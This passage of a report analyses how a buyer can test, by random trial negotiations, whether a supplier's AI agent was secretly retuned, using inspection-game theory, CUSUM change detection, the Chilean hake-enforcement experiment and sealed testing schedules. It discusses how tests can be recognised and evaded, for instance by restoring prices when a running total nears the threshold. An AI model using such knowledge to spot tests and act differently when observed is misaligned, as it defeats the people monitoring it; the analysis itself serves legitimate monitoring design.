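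The reason for a pause may not apply to the agent either. A round of 25 trial negotiations can miss a $4 rise because the prices happen to come out low. Another 25 the next day would have an independent 0.8 chance of detecting it, so the buyer gains nothing by waiting longer. Waiting also doesn't help if the change is of a kind the tests can't detect. A pause would be useful mainly for keeping the seller from noticing a cluster of unusual orders.

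### Predictable visits in Chilean fish markets

A field experiment in Chile compared predictable and unpredictable inspections. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduces, but many market vendors sell it anyway. For *Slippery Fish* (2022), Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak worked with the national fisheries agency to vary how it enforced the ban in 2015.

The experiment covered 106 circuits, which are groups of vendors that move together between markets on different days of the week. The researchers randomly assigned 83 circuits to receive visits from inspectors, who could confiscate the fish and fine the vendor $200, about two weeks' average earnings. Inspectors visited 39 of these circuits on a consistent schedule, such as the same weekdays at the same hour, and the other 44 on days that changed from week to week. The researchers also had inspectors visit some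 circuits once a week and others more often. In some areas, a campaign asked consumers not to buy hake during the ban.

To measure illegal sales, 29 mystery shoppers tried to buy hake during about 900 visits to stalls in September. The researchers never told the agency which vendors had offered hake.

Unpredictable inspections reduced the probability that a stall had hake for sale by 19 percentage points compared with circuits without inspections. Predictable inspections reduced it by 6 points, which is not statistically different from zero. The difference between these two effects is statistically significant (p = 0.036). Availability fell by 36 points in the circuits without inspections, so inspections account for only part of the decline over the month.

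Vendors apparently learned where and when they were safe. Those who had received visits in one market were more likely to sell hake in the other markets on their circuit. The evidence for this is weaker than for the main result, because the agency chose which market in a circuit to visit.

Vendors also learned how to pass an inspection. Some kept the hake in a cooler behind their price board and sold it only to customers who asked. Others put fresh hake on ice and said they had frozen it in August, before the ban, and inspectors were less likely to fine them. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls that still sold hake in inspected areas used one of these methods. Inspections without the consumer campaign reduced sales of openly displayed fresh hake by about 18 points. When hidden and supposedly frozen hake were also counted, the reduction was 13 points and no longer statistically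 significant.

Vendors hid their fish most often where inspectors' visits were both frequent and predictable. *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* (Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak, 2018), an earlier version of the study, found hiding about 3.5 times as common there as under any other schedule. The number of cases is small, since vendors hid fish at only about 3% of stalls in inspected circuits.

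The researchers explain this with a model in which each visit discourages illegal sales by making the vendor expect more visits, but also shows the vendor how inspectors search. In their simulations, frequent visits work better than infrequent ones at the start, worse for some weeks after vendors have learned to evade them, and better again in the long run. The experiment gives only weak support for the prediction that frequent visits work worse for a time. Frequent visits reduced sales by 7 points and infrequent ones by 16, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

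The parts seller can learn in the same way from any test it recognises. If the buyer always negotiates for 50 standard bolts, the seller can keep its promise on standard bolts and raise the price of everything else. The buyer would do better to imitate the mystery shoppers, who could buy hidden fish because vendors took them for customers. Unpredictable schedules added about 10% to the Chilean agency's programme costs, because inspectors had to be on call for longer, but a program can send a buyer's messages on any day at almost no extra cost. The buyer's main expense is making trial negotiations look like real orders, which may mean buying some of the parts.

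## How often and how thoroughly to test

A buyer that can only test from outside never gets the certain final check that ends Diamond's game, so it needs a plan that works for as long as it deals with the seller. The simplest plan is the random policy that Varas and colleagues recommend for motivating a firm, in which a round of tests has the same small chance of happening every day. The buyer still has to decide how often to run a round and how many negotiations to include in each.

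### When random rounds deter

The condition below is a new derivation and not a published result, though it takes only a few lines. Suppose the tester starts r rounds a day on average, at random times, and each round catches a retuned agent with probability d, independently of the others. The detection rate is then h = rd. A day of retuning earns the owner g and carries a chance h of paying the penalty P, so retuning does not pay when

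hP ≥ g

If a retuned agent earns the seller $1,000 a day (g = 1) and the penalty is $40,000 (P = 40), the detection rate h must be at least 0.025 a day. If each round of testing catches a retuned agent with probability d = 0.8, the buyer needs to run one round every 32 days on average. A retuned agent then lasts 1/h = 40 days on average and earns the seller $40,000, the same as the penalty. This leaves the seller indifferent between retuning and not, so a cautious buyer would test slightly more often.

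The condition applies to each day separately, so the seller gains nothing by restoring the old price after a while. If it plans to retune for ten days, the buyer has a 22% chance of catching it. On average, the seller earns $8,850 before it stops or the buyer catches it, and pays the same amount in penalties.

In the one-round game, the buyer tests slightly less often, in one ten-day period out of four, or once every 40 days. A seller caught in that game loses $50,000, made up of the $40,000 penalty and its gain for the period. Here the seller keeps that gain and loses only the penalty, so the buyer has to test 50/40 times as often, or once every 32 days.

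False alarms shorten the interval between rounds a little more. If an honest seller pays the full penalty for each false alarm and the two firms keep trading, the seller loses an average of raP a day. Deterrence then requires r(d − a)P ≥ g, which means a round at least every 30 days.

The seller also chooses how much to raise the price, and the condition has to hold for every increase it might choose. The next table assumes rounds of 25 negotiations every 32 days on average, and a seller that loses no orders by charging more.

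| Rise on every order | Gain per day | Detection probability | Average days to detection | Gain before detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $500 | 0.35 | 92 | $46,000 |
| $4 | $1,000 | 0.80 | 40 | $40,000 |
| $8 | $2,000 | above 0.99 | 32 | $64,000 |

A plan that barely deters a $4 rise therefore fails against both a smaller and a larger one. The buyer could deter the $2 rise with larger rounds. Larger rounds would not help against the $8 rise, because each round is already almost certain to detect it, so the buyer would have to test more often. One round every 20 days would be enough to deter all three, although the buyer would probably notice an $8 rise on its ordinary invoices first.

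### The cheapest size of round

If a round costs c, the buyer spends rc a day, which equals h × c/d. Because the seller's gain and the penalty determine h, the buyer should choose the round size with the lowest c/d, the cost per unit of detection probability, and then test often enough to reach the required h. In the running example c/d is $1,250, so testing costs $31.25 a day, or about $11,400 a year, while a retuned agent costs the buyer $2,000 a day.

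*API-TAIL* counts replies that the claimed model would rarely write, and its measurements show how the best round size depends on the circumstances. The table covers a provider that answers 10% of requests with the previous Qwen release, served by an outside provider. The average number of requests the tester sends per detection is the number of requests in a round divided by the detection probability. The columns with a fixed overhead add the equivalent of 200 requests to every round for work that does not depend on the round's size.

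| Requests per round | Short replies: detection probability | No fixed cost | With fixed cost | Long replies: detection probability | No fixed cost | With fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 526 | 1,579 | 0.41 | 244 | 732 |
| 200 | 0.33 | 606 | 1,212 | 0.69 | 290 | 580 |
| 400 | 0.62 | 645 | 968 | 0.93 | 430 | 645 |

Without a fixed cost per round, the smallest round is the cheapest for both short and long replies. With a fixed cost, rounds of 400 requests are best for short replies and rounds of 200 are best for long replies. Going from 200 to 400 requests nearly doubles the detection probability for short replies. For long replies, the probability is already 0.69 at 200 requests, so the extra requests add less.

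A round of 400 is cheaper than a round of 200 once the fixed cost per round exceeds the price of about 28 requests for short replies, or 375 for long replies. Since 200 requests cost less than 16 cents, 375 cost less than 30 cents. The larger round is therefore cheaper in both settings if an employee has to spend even a few minutes reading each result. Small rounds make sense only if the tester has automated the whole process.

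Automation can make frequent rounds cheap. Running the border-input test of Chauvin and colleagues every hour would cost an average of 52 cents a year per endpoint on the mostly inexpensive endpoints they monitored in 2026, and the initial search for suitable inputs cost less than half a cent. They also found that sending five prompts ten times each worked better than sending one prompt 50 times. A buyer would probably also learn more from negotiating over several kinds of part than from repeating the same order.

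In the textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) conclude that the audit cycle matters less than the detection rate within it. In their example, an auditor checks eight of a company's 20 controls each year and detects a fault in a checked control with probability 0.8, so it finds a given fault with probability 0.32 in one year and 0.69 over three. In the condition hP ≥ g, frequency and thoroughness matter equally, because doubling either r or d doubles h, and the buyer should increase whichever costs less. Their advice suits the automated checks they have in mind, which improve detection at almost no cost. But a fault in their example would last about three years on average, and the seller could earn a great deal in that time.

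In *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong, 2022), an employer chooses both the monitoring technology and its timing. When the employer wants lasting effort, the best technology produces rare signals of bad conduct at random times, and the employer dismisses the worker as soon as one arrives. Over time the signals become less frequent and more precise. The parts buyer has no reason to change its plan this way while the seller's gain and the penalty stay the same. If the seller came to depend more on the buyer's orders, P would rise and the buyer could test less often.

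### False alarms add up

Cost per unit of detection probability is misleading on its own because it ignores false alarms. If a round had no fixed cost and each negotiation cost $40, the buyer could cut c/d from $1,250 to about $317 by using rounds of a single negotiation, still with a = 0.05. It could even skip the negotiations and accuse the seller at random in 5% of rounds, which would cost nothing and catch 5% of retuned agents. The buyer could reach h = 0.025 by doing this every two days, but it would accuse honest and dishonest sellers equally often, every 40 days on average, so the accusations would not deter retuning.

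The buyer therefore has to count false alarms per year as well as per round. With a false-alarm probability of a = 0.05 per round and a round every 32 days, it accuses an honest seller once every 640 days on average. The chance of at least one false accusation within a year is 43%. A buyer with ten honest suppliers would make a false accusation about every two months.

The probability that an alarm is correct depends on how many sellers cheat. If one seller in sixteen has retuned its agent, as in the equilibrium of the one-round game, only 52% of alarms are correct. If testing deters every seller from cheating, all alarms are false.

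Tests that compare text would also raise alarms about harmless changes. In their 2025 monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues found suspected changes at a rate of roughly one per endpoint every 20 months, about as often as the false alarms in the running example. One provider, Nebius AI, told them that it makes changes regularly.

The buyer can run a second round to confirm an alarm before acting on it. If the errors in the two rounds are independent, the chance of accusing an honest seller falls from a to a², or from 0.05 to 0.0025. The chance of catching a retuned agent also falls, from d to d², or from 0.8 to 0.64, so the buyer has to start rounds more often to keep h at 0.025. Alternatively, the buyer can allow two attempts to confirm the alarm and accuse the seller if either succeeds. The table assumes that confirming rounds follow immediately.

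| Rule | Chance of accusing an honest seller | Chance of catching a retuned agent | Days between first rounds | Time between false accusations | Cost per day with an honest seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuse after one alarm | 0.05 | 0.80 | 32 | 1.8 years | $31 |
| Accuse if a second round confirms | 0.0025 | 0.64 | 26 | 28 years | $41 |
| Accuse if either of two further rounds confirms | 0.005 | 0.77 | 31 | 17 years | $36 |

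Confirmation is cheap because the buyer pays for it only after an alarm. If the buyer instead raised the threshold of its ordinary 25-negotiation rounds to bring a to 0.0025, d would drop to 0.38, and testing would cost about $66 a day.

But waiting for confirmation gives the seller more time. In their 2026 trial, Chauvin and colleagues counted a change as lasting only if the difference from the baseline stayed low for at least four days and then high for at least four more. If the parts buyer also waited four days, the seller would earn another $4,000, and the buyer would then have to cut the average time to a first detection from 40 days to 36.

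The independence of errors is a strong assumption. If one honest seller in twenty has an agent that always fails the test and the others never fail it, the average false-alarm probability is 5%, but a second round clears none of the sellers who were wrongly flagged. The results in *API-TAIL* suggest that false alarms concentrate on particular agents. With long replies, the test flagged one of the nine ordinary honest Gemma endpoints in 6.9% of rounds and none of the others in more than 0.7%. The honest endpoint that adds its own system prompt would fail two rounds in a row 62% of the time, even with short replies. Misses can repeat as well, which makes d² too optimistic for some changes. A confirming round is more useful to a buyer if it uses a different kind of test.

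### Average run lengths

The buyer now watches two averages, the time to an alarm when the seller is honest and the time to an alarm when it is not. Statisticians call these average run lengths. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) showed that, under certain assumptions, a tester can compare test procedures using these two averages alone.

In their game, the tester first announces a procedure that determines which observations trigger an alarm. The owner then decides whether to comply and, if not, how to spread the violation over time. Neither can change its decision later, and the game ends at the first alarm. The later the tester detects a violation, the more it loses and the less the owner loses. A false alarm harms both sides, but a later one does less harm.

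When the payoffs change slowly with time, they depend approximately on the two run lengths alone, which are the average number of rounds until an alarm if the owner complies (L₀) and if it does not (L₁). The owner's payoff from a violation is then −b + bνL₁, where b is its loss from immediate detection and ν is the rate at which delay reduces that loss. This has the same form as gL₁ − P, the gain collected before detection minus the penalty. If false alarms do not reduce the owner's payoff, the owner complies if gL₁ ≤ P, which is the condition hP ≥ g with time measured in rounds.

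The result splits the tester's problem into two steps. First, for any given L₀, the tester looks for the procedure with the smallest L₁, assuming the owner picks the violation that is hardest to detect. This step requires no knowledge of the payoffs. The tester then uses the owner's payoffs to choose the highest L₀ at which the owner still has no reason to cheat, so the owner complies in equilibrium.

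For a procedure that judges every round separately, L₀ is 1/a and L₁ is 1/d. In the running example, L₀ is 20 rounds (640 days) and L₁ is 1.25 rounds (40 days). The model doesn't include the cost of testing, so the buyer can't use it to decide how far apart the rounds should be, but can still use it to compare procedures that cost the same.

Avenhaus and Okada also solved a version in which the game has a fixed length and early detection has no value. Only the overall probabilities of a false alarm and a miss matter in that version, so the tester can wait until the last round to raise an alarm, when it will have more evidence. The seller of parts earns money every day, so the buyer can't wait that long, but it can still use the evidence from earlier rounds.

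### Adding up weak evidence

If trial prices are $5 above the old average in one round and $6 above it in the next, neither result alone may justify an alarm, but the two together are harder to attribute to chance. Bourazas, in lecture slides on quality control, explains that a test based only on the current observation discards useful information from recent ones. Losing that information does little harm when a change is large and sudden, but it delays detection of small, persistent changes.

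In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy, the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM. Suppose the buyer replaces its rounds of 25 negotiations with batches of four, one about every five days, which costs the same. After each batch, it takes the average price and subtracts the old average and another $2, half the rise it wants to detect. It adds the result to a running total, but resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. When the total passes a threshold, the buyer raises an alarm.

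Each batch lowers the total by an average of $2 if the seller is honest and raises it by an average of $2 after a $4 price increase. Resetting the total to zero prevents a long run of low prices from hiding a later increase. In this invented example, the seller raises its price after the second batch, and the threshold is $12.20.

| Batch | Average price compared with the old average | Change after subtracting $2 | Running total |
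|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$1 | −$1 | $0 |
| 2 | −$3 | −$5 | $0 |
| 3 | +$5 | +$3 | $3 |
| 4 | +$3 | +$1 | $4 |
| 5 | +$6 | +$4 | $8 |
| 6 | +$1 | −$1 | $7 |
| 7 | +$5 | +$3 | $10 |
| 8 | +$6 | +$4 | $14 |

The total passes the threshold at the eighth batch. A test that judged each batch separately with a = 0.05 would flag a batch only if its average were at least $6.60 above the old one, so it would have flagged none of these.

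By a standard approximation, this procedure leads the buyer to accuse an honest seller after an average of 125 batches, or 640 days, the same as with rounds of 25. But it detects a $4 rise after about 33 days instead of 40, so the seller earns $33,000 before it pays the $40,000 penalty. A buyer that accepts detection in 40 days can spend about a quarter less on negotiations.

With the cumulative-sum test, each doubling of the average time between false alarms adds only about a week to the detection delay. But the confirming round does better when the buyer wants false accusations to be very rare. To match the confirming round's 28 years between false accusations and 40-day delay, the cumulative-sum test would cost about $51 a day instead of $41, because the buyer spends at the same rate whether or not anything looks suspicious. The buyer could combine the two methods by negotiating more often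 when the running total is high.

Page judged his test by the two average run lengths. In *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, Lorden (1971) defined the best test as the one with the shortest worst-case expected delay in detecting a change, among all tests with an average time to a false alarm of at least γ. Lorden proved that Page's test is nearly optimal when γ is large, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024). *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) credits George Moustakides with proving in 1986 that it is exactly optimal for every γ. Both results assume that the tester knows the distribution of prices before and after the change.

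*Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) gives a simple rule for setting the threshold. If the tester measures the evidence on a logarithmic scale, a threshold of log γ guarantees an average of at least γ observations before a false alarm. The rule is very conservative. For γ = 125 batches, the buyer's threshold would be $19.30, and the actual time between false alarms would be about 11 years. Detecting a change would then take 51 days, which is too long to deter the seller, so the buyer would do better to find its threshold by simulation.

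An AI agent complicates the calculation because its replies may depend on earlier dealings. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking for a change in how the agent responds to a given history. These responses may keep shifting after the change. Tze Leung Lai showed in 1998 that the test remains nearly optimal for many kinds of dependent data. A buyer who does not know how a retuned agent would behave can use a betting score like the one in Richter and colleagues' test. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes cumulative-sum procedures based on such scores.

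Lorden's measure of delay assumes the worst case for both the date of the change and the observations before it. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) calls this measure pessimistic, since chance rarely produces the least helpful history. But a seller might produce it, because it sees every price its agent agrees to and can wait until the buyer's total is probably zero before raising the minimum.

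The seller can also stop early. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* warns that the usual criteria may be unsuitable for temporary changes when an alarm is too late once the change has ended. If the seller retunes for ten days, the buyer runs about two batches in that time, and a total that starts from zero has only about a 7% chance of passing $12.20 before the old price returns. The seller earns up to $10,000 and risks an average penalty of about $3,000. Testing in rounds of 25 at random times would have left the seller with no profit.

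The buyer could run some full rounds at random alongside the cumulative-sum test. Otherwise, a seller that knows the formula and can tell which orders are tests could track the running total itself and restore the old price whenever the total neared the threshold. Avenhaus and Okada rule this out by assuming that the owner cannot change its plan once the game has begun.

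## Announcing a testing policy and keeping to it

A random testing schedule deters the seller only if the buyer carries it out. In the one-round game, the buyer had an incentive to cut its testing whenever the seller looked honest, so the seller still retuned its agent in one round out of sixteen. The retuning stops altogether in this game if the buyer can announce how often it will test and cannot then go back on it. Game theorists call this inspector leadership.

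### What the tester gains by moving first

Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, based the idea on the inspector's freedom to announce in advance that it will inspect with a certain probability. The inspector can do this because it has promised nothing, whereas the other side has made a promise and cannot openly say that it may break it. For example, a buyer can say that it tests one round in four, but a seller that advertises a $100 minimum can hardly add that it will ignore the minimum in one round out of sixteen.

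Von Stengel gives the general solution for a game in which each side has two choices. The tester announces the same probability of testing that it would have used without an announcement, and the owner responds by staying honest. In the running example, this probability is 0.25, which leaves the seller indifferent between retuning and staying honest. The solution has the seller stay honest because, if it retuned at 0.25, the buyer could announce a slightly higher probability and make retuning a losing choice. At 0.26, for example, retuning costs the seller an average of $400 a round, while leaving the agent alone costs it nothing.

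Without the announcement, the buyer spends an average of $250 a round on tests and loses another $1,000 to undetected retuning. The announcement removes the loss from retuning, which cuts the buyer's total cost to just over $250 a round, or from $45,000 a year to about $9,000. The seller's average payoff is zero either way.

In the payoff table's symbols, the buyer's average loss falls from c/d to (c/d) × G/(G + P). This is a new calculation from the table, not a published formula. Since c is less than c/d, even a buyer that committed to testing every round would lose less ($1,000 a round) than one that made no commitment ($1,250 a round).

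The buyer should commit to a testing probability above the exact minimum. If it bound itself to 0.24, the seller would retune every round and the buyer would lose $16,400 a round. Chen, Hu and Jiang (2022), in *Strategic Signaling for Utility Control in Audit Games*, object that leadership models usually assume perfect information about the other side, which a defender rarely has. The objection is fair, but a margin for error costs little here. A probability of 0.35 costs $350 a round and deters a seller who gains up to $15,500, rather than the $10,000 the buyer expected. The buyer could also announce its probability as a minimum, so it can test more often if it learns it has underestimated the seller.

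Leadership helps the tester less if it has a fixed number of tests and the owner can count them. Von Stengel shows that the owner then stays honest while tests remain and cheats as soon as they run out. In the earlier example, the buyer has one perfect test for three rounds. With probability 2/7, it uses the test in one of the first two rounds, after which the seller retunes without risk. The seller earns $2,860 on average, the same as without the announcement.

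The buyer still benefits if a retuning costs it something even when detected. If an undetected retuning costs the buyer $10,000 and a detected one $2,500, the announcement reduces its average loss from $7,270 to $2,860. To deter the seller completely, the buyer should announce a frequency of testing instead of a number of tests. Von Stengel mentions this as a possible extension, in which a treaty would fix the overall frequency of inspections and a public randomising device would choose them. If each round has an independent chance of a test, the seller never reaches a point where the tests are over.

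### Why larger penalties work again

In the one-round game, a larger penalty led the buyer to test less and did not change the retuning probability. That result depended on the buyer being free to test less. The next table compares a buyer with that freedom to one that has announced the lowest testing probability that deters the seller from retuning.

| Penalty | Testing probability | Buyer's average loss per round, free to cut back | Buyer's average loss per round, bound by its announcement |
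|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0.42 | $1,250 | $417 |
| $40,000 | 0.25 | $1,250 | $250 |
| $90,000 | 0.125 | $1,250 | $125 |
| $190,000 | 0.06 | $1,250 | $63 |

The buyer tests equally often whether or not it commits to a testing policy. At every penalty in the table, the seller retunes in one round out of sixteen if the buyer doesn't commit, and never if it does. A larger penalty lets the buyer run fewer tests, and with commitment the buyer keeps the savings.

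This also explains much of the disagreement between Becker and Tsebelis. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* that traditional models of enforcement such as Becker's typically assume that the enforcer can commit. Tsebelis instead models police who cannot. Which model is the better guide to the parts market depends on whether the buyer can commit.

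Even a committed buyer would not want the penalty to be as large as possible. Raising it from $40,000 to $90,000 saves the buyer $125 a round, or five cents for each of the 2,500 parts it buys in a round. If the seller wanted more than that per part to accept the larger penalty, the buyer would do better to keep the smaller one.

### Publishing the rule but not the draw

Computer scientists who study security have made a similar case for openness. In the audit game of Blocki and colleagues, a defender can audit only one of several targets, and an adversary chooses which to attack. The defender commits to a probability of auditing each target and to a level of punishment, which burdens the defender whether or not anyone attacks. The adversary knows these commitments, either from watching the defender or because the defender has published its audit algorithm. For each target, Blocki and colleagues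 find the defender's best policy under which the adversary would attack that target, then select the best of these policies.

They give three reasons for assuming that the adversary knows the rule. The defender does better than in any Nash equilibrium of the game without commitment. The adversary's choice is also simple, so the outcome is easier to predict. Finally, the assumption follows the computer security principle that a system should remain secure even when everyone knows how it works. A buyer that relied on the seller's ignorance of its testing rule would be exposed if an employee who knew the rule went to work for the seller.

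Suppose the parts seller could gain $10,000 a round by retuning its agent on bolts, or $5,000 by retuning it on bearings, and tests of one do not reveal changes to the other. With the usual penalty, the buyer needs to test bolts with probability 0.25 and bearings with probability of about 0.14. The buyer can publish both probabilities. The seller then knows that neither kind of retuning is profitable, but it does not know what, if anything, the buyer will test this week.

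An announcement also spares the seller from guessing how often the buyer tests, which people did poorly in the experiment of Friehe and colleagues.

### Why the seller might not believe the announcement

Leadership works only if the owner believes that the tester will do what it announced. The parts seller has very little evidence of this, because good tests look like ordinary orders. An honest seller would notice one only through a false alarm. If the buyer tests one round in four with a = 0.05, a false alarm comes once in 80 rounds on average, or about every 800 days. For roughly the first two years, the seller can hardly tell a buyer that has quietly stopped testing from one that is still testing as announced.

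*Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) models a related doubt about whether an inspector is still able to inspect. Some inspectors lack capacity and audit only at a low fixed rate. Others choose between low and high effort, and even at low effort they audit more often than the constrained inspectors. Some firms always comply, while others violate the rules when they benefit from doing so. Both sides observe whether an audit took place. An audit catches a violation with a fixed probability, and the relationship ends if a violation is caught.

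Each period without an audit makes the firm more confident that its inspector lacks the capacity to audit. After enough such periods in a row, every firm willing to violate does so because it no longer expects an audit, even though every inspector with capacity is trying as hard as possible. Lukyanov calls this a capacity trap.

In Lukyanov's numerical example, a constrained inspector audits in 2% of periods, and a capable inspector who makes a high effort audits in 80%. An audit catches a violation 90% of the time. The firm initially thinks the two kinds of inspector are equally likely, so if it assumes a capable inspector would make a high effort, it expects an audit with a probability of 41%. If the firm considered only the current period, it would violate once that probability fell below 22%. By Lukyanov's formulas, one period without an audit lowers it to 15%.

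A firm that cares about the future has more to lose and may comply for longer. The trap is guaranteed after 61 missed audits if the firm values each period half as much as the one before, and after 575 if it values each period nine-tenths as much. These numbers are upper bounds from the proofs and do not predict when firms would start to violate. Lukyanov does not claim that a relationship will eventually fall into the trap, since an audit may come first.

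A clean audit, meaning one that finds no violations, changes the firm's belief about the inspector's capacity more than a missed audit does. In the same example, a missed audit multiplies the odds that the inspector lacks capacity by 4.9, and a clean audit divides them by 40, so one clean audit more than makes up for two missed ones. But a clean audit has this effect only if the firm learns that it took place, and a list of violations found would leave clean audits out.

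Unlike the firm in Lukyanov's model, the parts seller cannot see tests at all. It therefore learns nothing from silence, and silence won't remove any doubts it started with about the buyer's testing. The buyer could remove those doubts by publishing a log of completed rounds, including those that found no undisclosed changes. But once the log exists, every gap in it will count against the buyer, as missed audits do in the model.

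Missed audits weaken deterrence less when the testing programme is steady. Lukyanov finds that, among systems with the same average audit rate, one with a higher minimum and a lower maximum keeps the expected audit rate higher after any run of missed audits. If the rates in the example were 12% and 70% instead of 2% and 80%, the firm would still put the probability of an audit at 27% after one missed period, above the 22% needed to deter a violation in a single period. A buyer would therefore do better with a small testing budget that lasts through bad years than with a large one that its managers might cancel.

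### The temptation to stop

Even if the seller believes the announcement, the buyer has to keep testing an agent it expects to be unchanged. Each round costs $1,000 and finds nothing except occasional false alarms. After a year of clean results, a manager who cancels the programme saves $9,000 and can cite the results as the reason. Von Stengel notes that the inspector in his leadership game has the same problem, since it would stop inspecting an honest inspectee if it weren't bound by its commitment.

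Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, studied contracts in which the principal can audit the agent but cannot commit to doing so. The principal orders production from an agent, and only the agent knows whether its costs are high or low. The contract must give the agent a reason to comply and the principal a reason to audit. Some noncompliance remains in the optimal contract, because a principal that was sure of compliance would have no reason to pay for an audit. The principal also audits more often than it would if it could commit, and asks a high-cost agent for more output than it would if both knew the costs.

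In the parts game, the buyer tests with the same probability whether or not it can commit, because the penalty is fixed. In Khalil's model, the audit probability changes with commitment, presumably because the principal can rewrite the whole contract. But the remaining noncompliance has the same cause in both models. The buyer and seller could reduce it, though not to zero, by agreeing that the buyer keeps the penalty, as the inspector does in Kolokoltsov and colleagues' version of the game.

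An inspector that values learning can partly make up for being unable to commit to a testing policy. In the model of Che and colleagues, opportunities to break the rules come and go with a hidden state of the world, such as whether a new tax loophole is in circulation. The inspector learns about this state only while it is monitoring. If it considers only the present, it stops monitoring whenever things seem safe, then fails to notice when they become dangerous again. In the long run it does no better than an inspector that ignores its data. An inspector that values learning keeps monitoring at a reduced level even when things look safe, and because potential offenders know this, they commit fewer offences.

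The parts buyer has a similar motive, since it also uses its tests to decide what prices to offer. This may keep the buyer doing some testing through a long run of clean results. But each offender in Che and colleagues' model acts only rarely and ignores how its behaviour will affect later monitoring, whereas the seller deals with the buyer every day. The effect also disappears if offenders can see the inspector's detection data, because they can then work out how closely it is watching at any moment.

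This is compatible with the case for publishing clean audits, because the two models concern different kinds of information. In Lukyanov's model, the firm doubts that the inspector can audit at all, and a record of completed audits shows that it can. In Che and colleagues' model, offenders want to know where the inspector will look next. A buyer that tests at a fixed random rate can publish its results without revealing anything about its next test, because that test does not depend on them. A buyer that tests more after seeing something suspicious should publish only that it completed a round of testing.

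### Ways for a tester to bind itself

An ordinary contract can hardly enforce a promise to test at random. Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, notes that courts find it particularly hard to verify departures from a contract when the promises involve chance. A buyer that tests with a probability of 0.25 on each of 36 occasions a year will run nine tests on average, but in about one year in six it will run six or fewer by chance. A seller that learns of only six tests therefore cannot show that the buyer has broken its promise.

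A sealed schedule would solve this problem. The procedure below is this report's own suggestion. The closest idea in the inspection literature is von Stengel's imagined "roulette wheel", with a probability that both sides can verify. Before the year begins, the buyer chooses a long random number, called a seed, and keeps it secret. The buyer gives the seller a cryptographic hash of the seed, a short code that does not reveal the seed but would expose any later change to it. Both sides then wait for a public random number, such as the result of a national lottery. A formula in the contract turns the seed and the lottery result into a list of test dates. At the end of the year, the buyer reveals the seed, and the seller checks it against the hash and works out when the tests should have taken place.

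The lottery prevents the buyer from trying seeds until it finds one that requires few tests, and the secret seed prevents the seller from working out the dates in advance. Missing even one required test is now a clear breach, however many tests the buyer ran in total.

The schedule has two weak points. First, since tests look like ordinary orders, the buyer could skip them and later claim that ordinary orders placed on the right dates were tests. This would be harder if the formula also set which parts the buyer asks for and what it offers first. Second, once the seller knows which conversations were tests, it can study them and learn to recognise the next ones, as the fish vendors in Chile learned how inspectors searched. It would be safer for a neutral auditor to compare the schedule with the agent's records and tell the seller only whether the buyer had kept to the schedule.

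A buyer who has paid a testing firm in advance and cannot get a refund has no financial reason to cancel a round. The buyer must still decide how many tests to pay for. In a year of 36 rounds, a budget for nine tests would run out early almost half the time, while a budget for 14 would be enough in about 98% of years. *Efficient Committed Budget for Implementing Target Audit Probability for Many Inspectees* (Yim, 2009) studies this problem for an auditor with many inspectees, where money committed to audits that never happen could have been put to better use. Yim's rule, bounded simple random sampling, needs almost the smallest possible budget when the number of inspectees is large.

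A buyer with ten suppliers could save money in a similar way. If it drew tests for each supplier independently, it might need up to ten rounds at once, though five would be enough 98% of the time. If it instead chose five of the ten suppliers at random every 20 days, it would test each equally often on average and always know the cost in advance. But once a supplier recognised its test, it would be safe until the next draw.

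The buyer could also let someone else decide whether to test. In *Delegation as Commitment*, Melumad and Mookherjee (1989) consider a government that can commit only to overall figures for its tax audits, because the public cannot verify the details. They show that the government can do as well as it would with full commitment if it delegates audit policy to a manager whose pay depends only on those figures. Similarly, a testing firm that earned a fee for every completed round would have no reason to stop when the seller looked honest. But it would have a reason to invent rounds, so someone would have to check its work. The seller would also have to see the firm's contract, for the same reason that the buyer needs to see what binds the seller's agent.

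Ahmadzadeh models another way to make inspections credible, using a regulator that can commit to pollution limits but not to inspections. If a firm's report calls for an inspection and the regulator doesn't carry it out, the regulator must set a limit so strict that the firm would rather close. The regulator would gain nothing from the closure, so it inspects. This method makes only inspections that are certain to happen credible, and the regulator cannot do better with random ones. The limitation matters less for the parts buyer, because a sealed schedule turns a random policy into a list of fixed dates that only the buyer knows.

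The buyer could therefore agree to forfeit a sum for every scheduled round it skips, much like Schelling's house buyer with his bet. Applying Schelling's example to testing is also a suggestion. Skipping a round saves $1,000, so if the auditor examined one scheduled round in ten, the forfeit would have to exceed $10,000 to deter skipping.

The money should not go to the seller, and the seller should not have the power to waive it. If an honest seller pays the full penalty for every false alarm, it expects to lose $18,000 a year to the buyer's tests, and the buyer spends $9,000 on them. Both would gain that year by agreeing to cancel the programme. A seller that was planning to retune its agent would be even more eager to agree, and the buyer could not tell it from an honest one.

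## What happens after a change is detected

The calculations so far have assumed that the seller loses the penalty P as soon as it is caught by the buyer. In practice, somebody has to impose that loss. Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised this problem when experts were debating how to detect secret nuclear tests. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection may not deter violators unless they fear consequences that outweigh their gains. He returned to the question in a 1961 essay, "After Detection—What?". Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes his warning that a violator may expect to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

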